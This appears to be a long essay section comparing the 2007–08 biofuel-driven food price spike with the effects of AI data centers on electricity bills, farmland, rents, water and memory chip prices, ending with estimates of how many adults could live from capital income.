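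Fuel crops also took land from other crops. In 2007 US farmers planted 23 percent more land with corn and 16 percent less with soybeans. The main wheat exporters planted 36 percent more land with rapeseed and sunflowers in 2007 than in 2001, and slightly less with wheat. Mitchell estimates that if they had grown wheat on the extra land, world wheat stocks would have been almost as large in 2007 as in 2001, instead of falling by nearly half. This assumes that all the extra wheat would have gone into storage, but it would also have made wheat cheaper, so people would have used more and farmers would have planted less.

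### Why rice prices rose too

Which grain's price rose most depends on the dates used. The table compares figures from Mitchell, from Mongabay's *Global ban on biofuels would lead to immediate decline in food prices* (2008), and from *Testimony of Edward P. Lazear* (2008). Lazear chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president.

| Period | Corn | Wheat | Rice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
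| January 2005 to June 2008 | Almost +200% | +127% | +170% | Mitchell |
| January 2006 to spring 2008 | +125% | +136% | +217% | Mongabay |
| Year to March 2008 (US prices) | +37% | +123% | +36% | Lazear |

By the spring of 2008, the price of rice had risen more than the prices of other grains, although biofuel producers didn't use rice. Rosegrant (2008), in *Biofuels and Grain Prices*, explains how expensive corn could still make rice more expensive. Some people who usually ate corn switched to rice or wheat, and some farmers stopped growing rice or wheat to grow corn.

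But most of the jump in rice prices came from panic. Wheat prices rose 88 percent during 2007, and governments began to worry about having enough grain. India banned rice exports that October. Other countries restricted exports too, while importers tried to buy more than usual. Mitchell reports that the price of rice almost tripled between January and April 2008, even though harvests and stocks had hardly changed.

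Suppose exporters usually sell 30 million tons of rice. If some of them hold back 3 million tons and worried importers try to buy an extra 3 million, buyers want 33 million tons but only 27 million are for sale. The price can rise steeply even if nobody eats more rice or grows less.

### How much of the rise came from biofuels

Most estimates in the next table cover only the boom. *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2013) instead estimates the lasting effect of the US ethanol mandate.

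| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | 2002 to June 2008 | Subtracts the effects of energy costs and the weak dollar | Biofuels and their consequences caused 70–75% of the rise in food prices |
| Lazear | Year to March 2008 | Counts one year's growth in corn ethanol | About a third of the rise in corn prices, 3% of the rise in world food prices |
| Rosegrant | 2000 to 2007 | Simulates world markets with and without the faster growth of biofuels | 30% of the rise in grain prices |
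| National Research Council | 2007 to 2009 | Reviews 11 earlier estimates | A range of 20–40% for crop prices |
| Roberts and Schlenker | Lasting effect | Uses past harvests to measure how buyers and farmers respond to prices | Prices 20% higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 14–35% |

Mitchell starts from a 130 percent rise in world food prices. He attributes 15 to 20 percentage points to more expensive energy, about 20 to the falling dollar, and almost all of the remaining 90 or so to biofuels. He includes the effects of export bans and speculation in the biofuel share because he thinks neither would have happened if biofuels hadn't already raised prices. That share also includes the effects of anything else he left out or underestimated, so his estimate is probably too high.

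Lazear's figure is so low partly because he counted only ethanol added in a single year and left out biodiesel. Corn is also a small part of the world food index he used. The US Department of Agriculture's chief economist, Joseph Glauber, looked at all US biofuels over nearly the same period and attributed about 10 percent of the rise in world food prices to them.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up a 30 percent rise in prices with 30 percent of the rise in prices. If corn goes from $2 to $8 a bushel, 30 percent of the rise is $1.80, while a 30 percent rise from $2 is 60 cents. Mitchell makes this mistake when he describes Rosegrant's results, and the National Research Council uses its range of 20 to 40 percent in both senses. Both also misreport Lazear's 3 percent as an increase in prices, when he meant 3 percent of the increase.

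Roberts and Schlenker try to separate cause and effect using unusually good or bad harvests, which mostly result from the weather. A bad harvest makes food scarcer without changing what people want to eat, so the rise in price shows how much buyers cut back when food gets more expensive. A bad harvest also leaves less grain in storage, which raises the price farmers expect the following year. The extra planting that follows shows how supply responds to price.

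Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012), in *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, estimate that when the price of staple crops rises by 1 percent, farmers produce 0.11 percent more and buyers use 0.05 percent less. US ethanol takes about 5 percent of the world's calories from corn, wheat, rice and soybeans, so

price increase = 5% ÷ (0.11 + 0.05) = 31%.

Farmers replace about 3.4 of the 5 percentage points by growing more, and other buyers give up the remaining 1.6. If a third of the corn's calories return as animal feed, the loss falls to 3.3 percent and the price rises by about 21 percent.

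The short-run effect can be much larger, because farmers can't grow more until the next season. If 3.3 percent of the world's staples suddenly went into fuel, stocks were empty and harvests couldn't grow, the price would have to rise by 67 percent before buyers cut back enough to make up the difference. Large stocks would limit the increase, but US corn stocks fell by a third during the 2006/07 season. Roberts and Tran (2012) attribute 11 to 30 percent of the rise in food prices between 2005 and 2011 to the US mandate, and find that it may have made the first price spike worse.

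Ethanol can't explain the whole spike. Prices fell sharply from the fall of 2008, when the financial crisis reduced demand, even though distilleries used 22 percent more corn in 2008/09 than the year before.

Economists also disagree about the other causes. Lazear blames bad weather for much of the rise in wheat prices and attributes 18 percent of the rise in food prices to growing demand in developing countries. Mitchell replies that better harvests elsewhere more than made up for the grain exports lost in Australia, Europe and Ukraine in 2007. He also points out that world use of grain for purposes other than biofuel had been growing more slowly than in the late 1990s.

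The best-supported estimate seems to be that US ethanol caused a lasting increase of around 20 percent in staple prices. European biodiesel would add to that. Biofuels probably raised prices by more during the spike because they had helped to run down stocks, but their share of the spike depends on how much of the panic we attribute to them.

### Whether governments created the demand

Lazear argued that the mandate had not yet made any difference, because corn ethanol was profitable without it. Official forecasts for 2008 put the US ethanol supply at 9.15 billion gallons, slightly above the 9 billion that the law required. He did not estimate the effects of the tax credit and the tariff.

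In a study described by the National Research Council, Bruce Babcock and Jacinto Fabiosa attribute 36 percent of the rise in corn prices between 2005 and 2009 to ethanol. They attribute 8 of those 36 percentage points to mandates and tax credits, and the other 28 to high oil prices and other market forces. They count the extra demand for ethanol after bans on MTBE, the gasoline additive it replaced, as a market force. But those bans were laws too, so governments were responsible for more than 8 percent of the rise.

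A mandate can also encourage investment before it becomes binding. A company deciding in 2006 whether to build a distillery would have known that the law guaranteed a large market for ethanol even if oil became cheap again. So Mitchell is probably right that there would have been less biofuel without government support, although expensive oil would still have created some demand.

The part of biofuel demand that came from expensive oil is the closest parallel to AI companies bidding for farmland. Drivers outbid poor families for corn by buying fuel, without anyone forcing them to, and most probably never thought about the price of food in other countries.

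### Who paid for it

Most Americans hardly noticed the higher price of grain in their food. World food prices rose 43 percent in the year to March 2008, but US consumer food prices rose only 4.5 percent because crops are a small part of the price of most American groceries. The National Research Council estimates that a 20 to 40 percent rise in crop prices adds only 1 to 2 percent to the price of most processed foods, such as breakfast cereal and bread. Meat prices rise more because animals eat so much grain.

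Poor families buy food that is much closer to the raw crop, and they spend a larger share of their money on it. According to Lazear, food makes up about 14 percent of a typical American's spending and 43 percent of spending in Africa. People in sub-Saharan Africa who live on less than a dollar a day may spend as much as 70 percent on food.

In a working paper, Roberts and Schlenker (2010) estimate that a 30 percent price increase would cost the world's food consumers $155 billion a year. That is about $22 per person for staple calories, or 6 percent of the income of someone who lives on a dollar a day. Most of the money goes to farmers, so much of the loss is a transfer from countries that import food to countries that export it. Most developing countries import more food than they export.

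Higher food prices help farmers in poor countries only if they sell more food than they buy. Suppose a family eats 800 kilograms of grain a year and the price doubles from $200 to $400 a ton. A family that grows 1,000 kilograms sells the other 200 and earns $40 more. A family that grows 500 has to buy 300 and pays $60 more. A landless family has to buy all 800 and pays $160 more.

Maros Ivanic and Will Martin of the World Bank used household surveys from nine low-income countries to estimate in 2008 that higher food prices had pushed about 105 million people into poverty. Derek Headey later compared polls from around the world and found that fewer people reported trouble affording food in 2008 than a few years earlier, largely because incomes had grown quickly in countries such as China and India, where food prices also rose less.

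Both findings can be true, because Ivanic and Martin estimated the effect of higher prices alone, while Headey's polls also reflect rising incomes. But growth in Asia didn't help families in countries where incomes didn't rise.

Unrest broke out in many poorer countries. Rosegrant lists food riots in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Haiti, Indonesia, Senegal and Somalia. The World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency, said it needed more money just to keep up its existing work.

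### How farmers and governments responded

American farmers adjusted within a few years. Between 2005/06 and 2009/10, annual use of corn for ethanol rose by about 3 billion bushels. The annual harvest grew by 2 billion bushels, and animals ate about 1 billion fewer, but they got roughly the same weight in extra distillers grains from the distilleries. Farmers also returned most of the soybean fields they had switched to corn in 2007 to soybeans in 2008, according to World Grain's *U.S. corn, soybean acreage up in response to ethanol*. But some of the growth in harvests would have happened without ethanol, and it could then have made food cheaper.

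Part of the extra supply came from new farmland. In their 2010 paper, Roberts and Schlenker estimate that a 30 percent price rise expands the world's staple crop area by about 2 percent, or 30 million acres. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the US mandate had raised corn prices by 30 percent and other crop prices by 20 percent, and had added about 5 million acres to US cropland between 2008 and 2016.

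Governments were slower to change their biofuel policies. In the spring of 2008, the governor of Texas asked for an exemption from the federal mandate, and the governor of Connecticut asked Congress to suspend it (eFeedLink 2008). The Environmental Protection Agency rejected Texas's request that August. In Rosegrant's model, ending the use of food crops for fuel worldwide after 2007 would lower the price of corn by 20 percent by 2010, and the price of cassava, a staple for many poor Africans, by 14 percent.

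Congress let the tax credit and the tariff expire at the end of 2011 but kept the mandate, which is still in force in 2026. The European Union now limits how much fuel from food crops can count toward its renewable energy targets. DTN's *USDA Reports Summary* (2025) gave a November forecast of 5.6 billion bushels of corn for ethanol from a harvest of 16.8 billion, a third of the crop. Krueger (2026) reports the same forecast for 2026/27 in *May WASDE predicts corn use for ethanol at 5.6 billion bushels*. By then many farmers and distilleries depended on ethanol for their income, which presumably made the mandate harder to repeal.

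Growth in demand for ethanol slowed because the gasoline market could absorb little more of it, not because food was expensive. By the early 2010s, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, nearly all US gasoline already contained 10 percent ethanol, and Americans were buying less gasoline than before. AI companies' demand for land and energy has no similar limit.

So far, data centers' demand for land is much smaller than that of biofuels. At the yields in the 2025 forecast, the corn for US ethanol takes up about 30 million acres, roughly twelve times the land that all the world's data centers would need in 2030 if they ran on solar power. If machines someday took the equivalent of a fifth of the world's staple crops instead of a twentieth, the same estimates of how farmers and buyers respond would imply that food prices roughly triple. Those estimates come from much smaller changes,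 and farmers could adapt more over several decades. If prices did triple, people would use only about 6 percent less of these crops on average, but the poorest would probably have to cut back far more.

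## What data centers have done to power, land and water so far

AI companies have so far put much more pressure on electricity than on farmland. The IEA estimates that data centers used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. Their use grew 17 percent that year, while total electricity use grew 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. These figures imply that data centers accounted for about 7.5 percent of the worldwide increase.

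The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook projects that data centers will use 1,000 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, up from 950 billion in its earlier projection, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency also tracked 93 large AI sites, partly through satellite images. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that their combined capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years. When finished, the sites could need about 50 gigawatts, roughly as much as Great Britain.

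World totals are a poor guide to prices, because each grid has to meet its own demand. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, companies plan far more data centers than the grid can currently support, although the IEA doesn't expect all of them to be built.

### How new demand reaches household bills

The best-documented price increases are in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Besides running a market for electricity, PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. It normally holds each auction three years before the capacity is needed. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every power station it accepts receives the same price, which depends on the most expensive offer needed.

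Suppose a region needs 100 megawatts of capacity, and the most expensive power station it needs charges $50 per megawatt per day. That price applies to all 100 megawatts, so customers pay $5,000 a day. Then a data center adds 2 megawatts of demand, and the next power station charges $200. The price rises to $200 for each of the 102 megawatts. The data center pays $400 a day, while the other customers pay $20,000, four times as much as before for the same capacity. Their extra $15,000 goes to the owners of power stations that already existed.

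Those owners are in the same position as the landowner in the earlier farm example. The supply of power stations is fixed until somebody builds more, so new demand raises the rent that the owners earn.

The real auctions show the same pattern. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites estimates that large new customers, mostly data centers, raised the total cost of the auction for 2026/27 by 82 percent but the amount of capacity PJM bought by only 0.7 percent. Without a cap on the price, they would have raised the cost by an estimated 278 percent and the capacity by 5.1 percent.

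Electricity suppliers pay for capacity according to how much their customers use at peak times, and pass the cost on:

monthly cost = household's share of the peak in megawatts × price per megawatt-day × 30.4 days.

In New Jersey, the price rose from $53.60 for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. For a household whose share of the peak is 3 kilowatts, the monthly cost would rise from about $5 to about $25.

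### How much of the cost comes from data centers

The next table shows the price across most of PJM and how much of the total cost its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to data centers. Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* lists the monitor's estimate for each auction. Each delivery year starts in June.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Attributed to data centers |
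|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (64%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The share in the last column falls even though demand from data centers kept growing. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) shows that PJM's forecasts included 7,900 megawatts of data centers in the first of the four auctions with an estimate and 21,500 in the last. The cap explains most of the fall in the share, since it has held down the price in the last three auctions. Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, reports that PJM simulated the latest auction without a cap and got a price of $554.72 and a total cost of $29.7 billion.

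Unlike the prices in the table, the data-center share is an estimate. The monitor calculates what each auction would have cost without data centers and attributes the difference to them. But other things also made capacity scarce. Hammer mentions that PJM lost more than 9 gigawatts of power stations to retirement between 2023 and 2025, and that new rules give wind and solar farms less credit. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortage to both the surge in data centers and global supply-chain problems.

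These causes overlap. Data centers would have raised the price much less if companies could have built power stations quickly, so we could also attribute much of the same increase to construction delays. The monitor estimated how much customers would have saved without data centers, which is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether AI made their electricity more expensive.

Much of the money pays for capacity that data centers may never need. In the auction for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was due to data centers that companies hadn't yet built, according to Utility Dive. PJM's forecasts for 2025 were too low in some areas and too high in others. The large customers it had forecast used 14 percent more power than expected in the Chicago area and 12 percent more in Dominion's area, which is mostly in Virginia. In three other areas, none of the expected growth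 happened.

High prices have also attracted few new power stations. The July 2026 auction secured only 525 megawatts from new stations and upgrades, leaving PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its target. Lahvis and colleagues cite a study which found that new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to grid agreement. So even if the price of electricity eventually falls to the cost of power from new stations, as argued earlier, people may pay high bills for years before it does.

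### What people paid

In June 2025, monthly electricity bills in New Jersey rose by between $22.67 and $28.02, depending on the utility. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* reports that the state's regulator called capacity prices at PJM, the regional grid operator, "the main driver". The regulator didn't calculate how much of the increase came from data centers.

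If higher capacity prices caused the whole $26.87 rise in the typical monthly PSE&G bill, data centers account for roughly $21 of it. By the monitor's figures, the capacity price would have been about $100 without data centers, instead of $269.92. New Jersey's price had been $53.60 the year before, so data centers caused nearly four fifths of the increase in the capacity price.

The effect on electricity bills varies a lot between places. Maryland's consumer advocate expected monthly bills in 2026/27 to rise by $2.50 for Pepco customers and fall by $3.36 for BGE customers after credits. In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, regulators approved an increase of $11.24 a month for 2026. They didn't say how much of it, if any, was due to data centers.

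The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose from $76.16 per MWh in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026, but data centers weren't the main reason. More than 60 percent of the increase came from the price of electricity itself, which was exceptionally high in January. Monitoring Analytics attributes $11.11 of the $114.50 to data centers. For a household that uses 10.6 MWh a year, that would be about $118 a year, or $10 a month.

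That figure covers only capacity. Data centers also raise the price of electricity and the cost of transmission lines (Utility Dive, 2026), so their full effect is probably larger.

### When new demand makes power cheaper

A new customer can also lower everybody else's bills, because much of what a utility spends is fixed:

fixed cost per kilowatt-hour = (existing fixed costs + new fixed costs) ÷ (existing sales + new sales).

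Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed costs. A data center then buys another 2 billion. If the utility doesn't have to build anything, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.3 cents. If it has to spend $300 million a year on new power lines and power stations, that figure rises to 10.8 cents. The other customers gain only if the new spending is less than $200 million a year.

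Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle found evidence of this benefit in US states between 2019 and 2024. After inflation, electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew faster. In North Dakota, demand grew by almost 40 percent, partly because of data centers, and the average price fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Virginia, demand grew by 14 percent and the price fell by about 1 cent. A study that Amazon commissioned from the consultancy E3 found that Amazon's data centers paid utilities at least as much as it cost to serve them.

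Low prices may have caused some of the growth, because companies like to build where power is cheap and plentiful. The figures also end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Berkeley Lab and the market monitor can both be right, because growth lowered prices while grids had spare capacity and raised them once a large region ran short.

How utilities buy power also affects how much new demand raises prices. A utility that owns its power stations and charges customers for the cost of running and building them doesn't have to pay more for the old ones when demand grows. In PJM's auctions, one new customer can raise the price paid to every power station. The IEA's November outlook found no consistent link between data centers and electricity prices worldwide, as we would expect if the effect depends on spare capacity and local rules.

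Virginia may be moving from the first situation to the second. The state legislature's auditor found in 2024 that data centers were paying their share of costs, but projected that a typical household served by Dominion could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, in 2024 dollars, if data center growth continued without limits.

A grid needs extra capacity for only a few hours a year, so data centers that reduce their use at those times are much easier to accommodate. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that grids across the United States could connect 76 gigawatts of new demand, about a tenth of the national peak, if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of shutting off for about 22 hours. But someone would still have to generate the electricity they use during the rest of the year.

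### Land, farms and rents

Data centers take up very little land. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, covers roughly 1,000 acres. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that six of its eight buildings have a capacity of 618 megawatts, so the whole campus should have about 820 megawatts. If all the world's data centers, with about 120 gigawatts of capacity, used as much land per megawatt, they would cover about 146,000 acres, equal to 0.004 percent of the world's cropland. Solar farms to power them would need far more land than the buildings.

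But companies pay very high prices for suitable sites. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, a developer reportedly paid $615 million for 97 acres in 2025. That is about $6.3 million an acre, around a thousand times the average price of US cropland. A farmer or homebuilder can't compete for land at that price. However, the price reflects access to power and fiber-optic cables and permission to build, so prices like this don't extend to ordinary farmland. Data centers also pay so much local tax that Loudoun has been able to lower its tax rate on homes.

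The gains from selling a farm go to its owner. In neighboring Prince William County, landowners supported a plan to put data centers on more than 2,000 acres, including farms, because it would have made their land far more valuable. A judge struck down the plan's approval in 2025. Around two fifths of US farmland is rented, and a tenant farmer whose landlord sells to a developer loses the lease and gets nothing from the sale. There seems to be no national count of these lost leases. Data centers take up too little farmland to affect food prices, but losing a lease can end a tenant's business.

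Rising rents near large construction sites are a more serious problem. Kern reports that rents in Abilene are up nearly 50 percent. The likely cause is that construction workers are moving to the city faster than builders can add homes. In the household budget from the first section, a 50 percent increase would raise the cost of shelter from $400 to $600 a month. That $200 increase is nearly ten times the estimated $21 that data centers added to an electricity bill in New Jersey.

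Some residents of Abilene have also benefited. The city's sales tax revenue was 34 percent higher through May 2026 than a year earlier. Oracle representatives expect the project to bring Abilene about $30 million a year and promise 1,000 long-term jobs, but the *Texas Tribune* put the number of workers needed to run the campus at about 100. If the smaller number is right, rents may fall again once the construction workers leave. In the meantime, homeowners and landlords gain, while tenants without construction jobs mostly pay more.

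### Water

Data centers use water to cool their computers, as do many of the power stations that supply them to generate electricity. Berkeley Lab estimated in 2024 that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, about as much as 580,000 Americans use at home in a year. Generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons, including evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams.

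Farming uses far more water than data centers. Irrigation in the United States consumes about 73 billion gallons a day, so in less than six hours it uses as much as data centers consumed directly in all of 2023. If we include the water used to generate their electricity, it takes about three days. Data centers have grown a great deal since then, but they would have to grow many times over before they seriously competed with farms for water nationally.

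Data centers can still use a large share of a town's water. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. The city went to court to keep this figure secret and released it only after a long dispute with *The Oregonian*. Google was paying to expand the city's water system, so its large share doesn't mean that residents went short.

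In Santiago, Chile, Google received permission in 2020 for a data center that could have used 169 liters of water a second, or 14.6 million liters a day, during a drought that had lasted about a decade. Residents campaigned against it. In 2024, an environmental court partly revoked the permit because the assessment hadn't properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google then said it would start again with an air-cooled design, which uses less water on site but often more electricity.

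Officials often don't know how much water data centers use. In September 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's water agency to enforce its reporting rules and audit data centers' water use, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

### Memory chips and grid equipment

AI companies also compete with other buyers for memory chips. AI chips need a lot of fast memory, and manufacturers have moved production from ordinary memory to the more profitable kinds used in data centers. The research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

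The rise in memory prices is the increase in this section that we can most clearly attribute to AI. It affects people everywhere, not just those near a data center. Suppose a $200 phone contains $40 of memory. If the price of memory doubles and the manufacturer passes on the increase, the phone costs $240. People can postpone buying a phone, unlike food, but a family that depends on one for work or payments may find the increase hard to avoid.

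The shortage of grid equipment has other causes besides data centers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that large transformers cost 77 percent more than in 2019, but utilities were also replacing old equipment, connecting wind and solar farms and preparing for electric cars. Lahvis and colleagues also report that high global demand for equipment has made new gas power stations significantly more expensive.

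These shortages make the electricity problem harder to solve. A company that orders a gas turbine for its own data center may delay a utility that wants one to supply everybody else. Some companies are building power stations outside the grid, as Chevron is doing for a Microsoft data center in Texas. These projects avoid adding demand to the local electricity market, but they still compete with utilities for turbines.

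### Making data centers pay

Regulators increasingly require data centers to pay for the equipment built to serve them. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator told the utility AEP Ohio to charge large new data centers for at least 85 percent of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Data centers' requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Companies had apparently requested a lot of power that they weren't prepared to pay for. Later that year, Virginia approved similar minimum charges for the largest electricity customers.

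On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. In Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, says the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. The earlier capacity auction example shows why. The data center paid its own bill of $400 a day in full, but the other customers still paid $15,000 more.

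Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power stations or buy capacity in a separate auction. In the example, the data center would then pay for the expensive power station and the other customers would keep paying $50. This would protect households and still let companies build as many data centers as they were willing to pay for.

PJM has moved part of the way toward this. It plans a one-time purchase of capacity to make up the shortfall from its July auction. Its original plan spread the cost over all customers in each area. On September 29, 2026, federal regulators accepted the plan but suspended it for five months, saying this way of dividing the cost might be unfair. On October 29, PJM proposed to base each area's share on the growth of its large customers. If PJM bought all 6,831 megawatts at the maximum price of $555 per megawatt per day, the purchase would cost about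 $1.4 billion a year, before subtracting what the new power stations earned in the regular auctions.

Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, reports that the market monitor and consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to postpone its next regular capacity auction. PJM refused, and on November 27 the advocates asked federal regulators to step in before bidding opened on December 9. *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*, by Phillips, reports the monitor's warning that forecast data centers could add $5 billion to $10 billion to the auction's cost. PJM replied that it was already short of capacity and that the price cap would keep costs from rising above current levels.

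Some communities have blocked data centers. The city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a project near the wells that supply its water. A local ban can protect wells, farmland and rents, but it does little about electricity prices, because everyone on a regional grid shares them. Maryland's consumer advocate complained that hardly any of the data centers driving up PJM's costs were in Maryland.

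### The pause in Texas

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit all data centers waiting to connect to Texas's own grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Approvals would stop until the audits were complete. The audit covered as many as 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. He also told regulators to make data centers pay for all the grid equipment they need.

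One aim was to find out how much of the demand was real. Large projects had asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand. The head of the state's utility commission expected much of that demand never to materialize. A 2025 law already required companies to disclose duplicate requests, prove that they control a site, and accept having their power cut off in an emergency.

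The pause on permits lasted about eight weeks. The state's environmental agency resumed its reviews on November 16, after hearing that the grid operator had finished gathering information, although the audit reports weren't due until December 10. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, where opponents worry about water and energy bills.

The restart of data center permits in Texas may also be brief. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had often criticized him over data centers and takes office in January. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules.

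Texas had welcomed data center companies, but its governor still restricted them while their effects on most households were fairly small. This is some evidence for Smith's expectation that governments would act before AI used up the energy people need, though it comes from a state where nearly everyone still earns a living from work and politicians need their votes. We can't conclude that data centers decided the election or that the pause lowered anyone's bill.

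### Whether anyone has been priced out

There seems to be no well-documented case of a household losing access to food, water or electricity because of data centers alone. Most people affected have paid more for things they could still afford. The household in the first section had $1,400 a month left over, so an extra $21 for electricity would be unwelcome but not dangerous.

However, averages can hide households that could already barely pay their bills. The National Energy Assistance Directors Association, which represents the state officials who help poor families with energy bills, estimates that about one in six US households is behind on its energy bills. For such a household, an extra $21 a month could mean losing power instead of catching up. Researchers could estimate how often this has happened by comparing disconnections inside and outside PJM before and after June 2025, adjusting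 for weather and other price changes.

Abilene probably comes closest to a case of people being priced out. Suppose a family there has $1,300 a month and needs $1,200 for the subsistence bundle, including $400 for rent. If its rent rises by half, the bundle costs $1,400 and the family is $100 short. It can move to a cheaper town, share a home with relatives or ask for help, so it has been priced out of Abilene but not out of shelter altogether. Moving works because rents haven't risen this much everywhere and the family can probably still find work in another town.

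## How many people could live from capital income

If machines did all the work, the family in Abilene would have to live on what it owned or what others gave it, and moving to another town wouldn't help. Most of the world's adults own too little to live on.

### Who owns the world's wealth

The *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about three quarters of the world's household wealth, while the poorest half own about 2 percent. Wealth here means everything people own, such as houses, land, savings and shares, minus their debts. The estimates cover people over 20, divide a couple's wealth equally between the partners and adjust for price differences between countries (Andreescu, Brassac and colleagues, 2025, *World Inequality Report 2026 Technical Notes for Figures and Tables*).

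The next table shows how much income each group's average wealth would produce. The shares come from World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the same report, and the average for the poorest half comes from Bloomberg Law's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). The average for the middle group follows from the other figures.

| Group of adults | Share of wealth | Average wealth | Daily income at 4% | Daily income at 20% |
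|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest half | 2% | $7,550 | $0.83 | $4.14 |
| Middle 40% | 23% | About $90,000 | $10 | $50 |
| Richest tenth | 75% | About $1.2 million | $130 | $650 |

At a 4 percent return, the average adult in the poorest half would get less than a third of the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. At 20 percent, that adult would be above the line. But many people in this group own far less than its average, and some owe more than they own.

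According to the *Global Wealth Report 2026* from the Swiss bank UBS, 42.1 percent of adults had less than $10,000 in wealth at the end of 2025, 41.1 percent had between $10,000 and $100,000, and 16.8 percent had more than $100,000. These figures use market exchange rates and cover 56 markets with about 3.85 billion of the world's 5.6 billion adults. They leave out most poor countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh, so they make the world's adults look wealthier than they are.

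### How much wealth would be enough

If prices stay steady, the formula for the wealth a household needs comes down to its yearly budget divided by the yearly return.

The next table uses two annual budgets for one adult. The lower is the extreme poverty line, $1,095. About 10 percent of the world's people live below it, according to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*. The higher is $20,000, a modest budget for someone living alone in a rich country. The table also shows what both budgets would be if prices tripled. The percentages in parentheses are the shares of adults in the 56 markets who own that much wealth. Most are estimates, because UBS publishes only broad wealth bands and the total wealth in each.

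| Yearly budget for one adult | Wealth needed at 4% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,095 | $27,400 (40%) | $10,950 (56%) | $5,475 (60%) |
| $3,285 (three times the price) | $82,100 (20%) | $32,900 (37%) | $16,400 (49%) |
| $20,000 | $500,000 (5%) | $200,000 (11%) | $100,000 (17%) |
| $60,000 (three times the price) | $1.5 million (1%) | $600,000 (4%) | $300,000 (8%) |

At a 4 percent return, 40 percent of adults could live at the poverty line on income from their capital. Tripling the price of subsistence would cut that share to 20 percent. Even at a 20 percent return, five out of six adults couldn't pay for the rich-country budget at today's prices.

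The 40 percent covers only adults in the 56 markets. If nobody in the missing countries owned as much as $27,400, the share of the world's adults who did would be 27 percent. The 40 percent also leaves out the cost of supporting children. There are about three people for every two adults, so if each adult had to support an equal share of the children, the wealth needed would rise to about $40,000, and the share in the 56 markets would fall to 33 percent.

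On the other hand, in many poor countries the poverty line is less than half as high when converted at market exchange rates. If half the money were enough everywhere, about 52 percent of adults would own enough to live at the poverty line from capital income. So the share is perhaps a quarter to a half, on paper.

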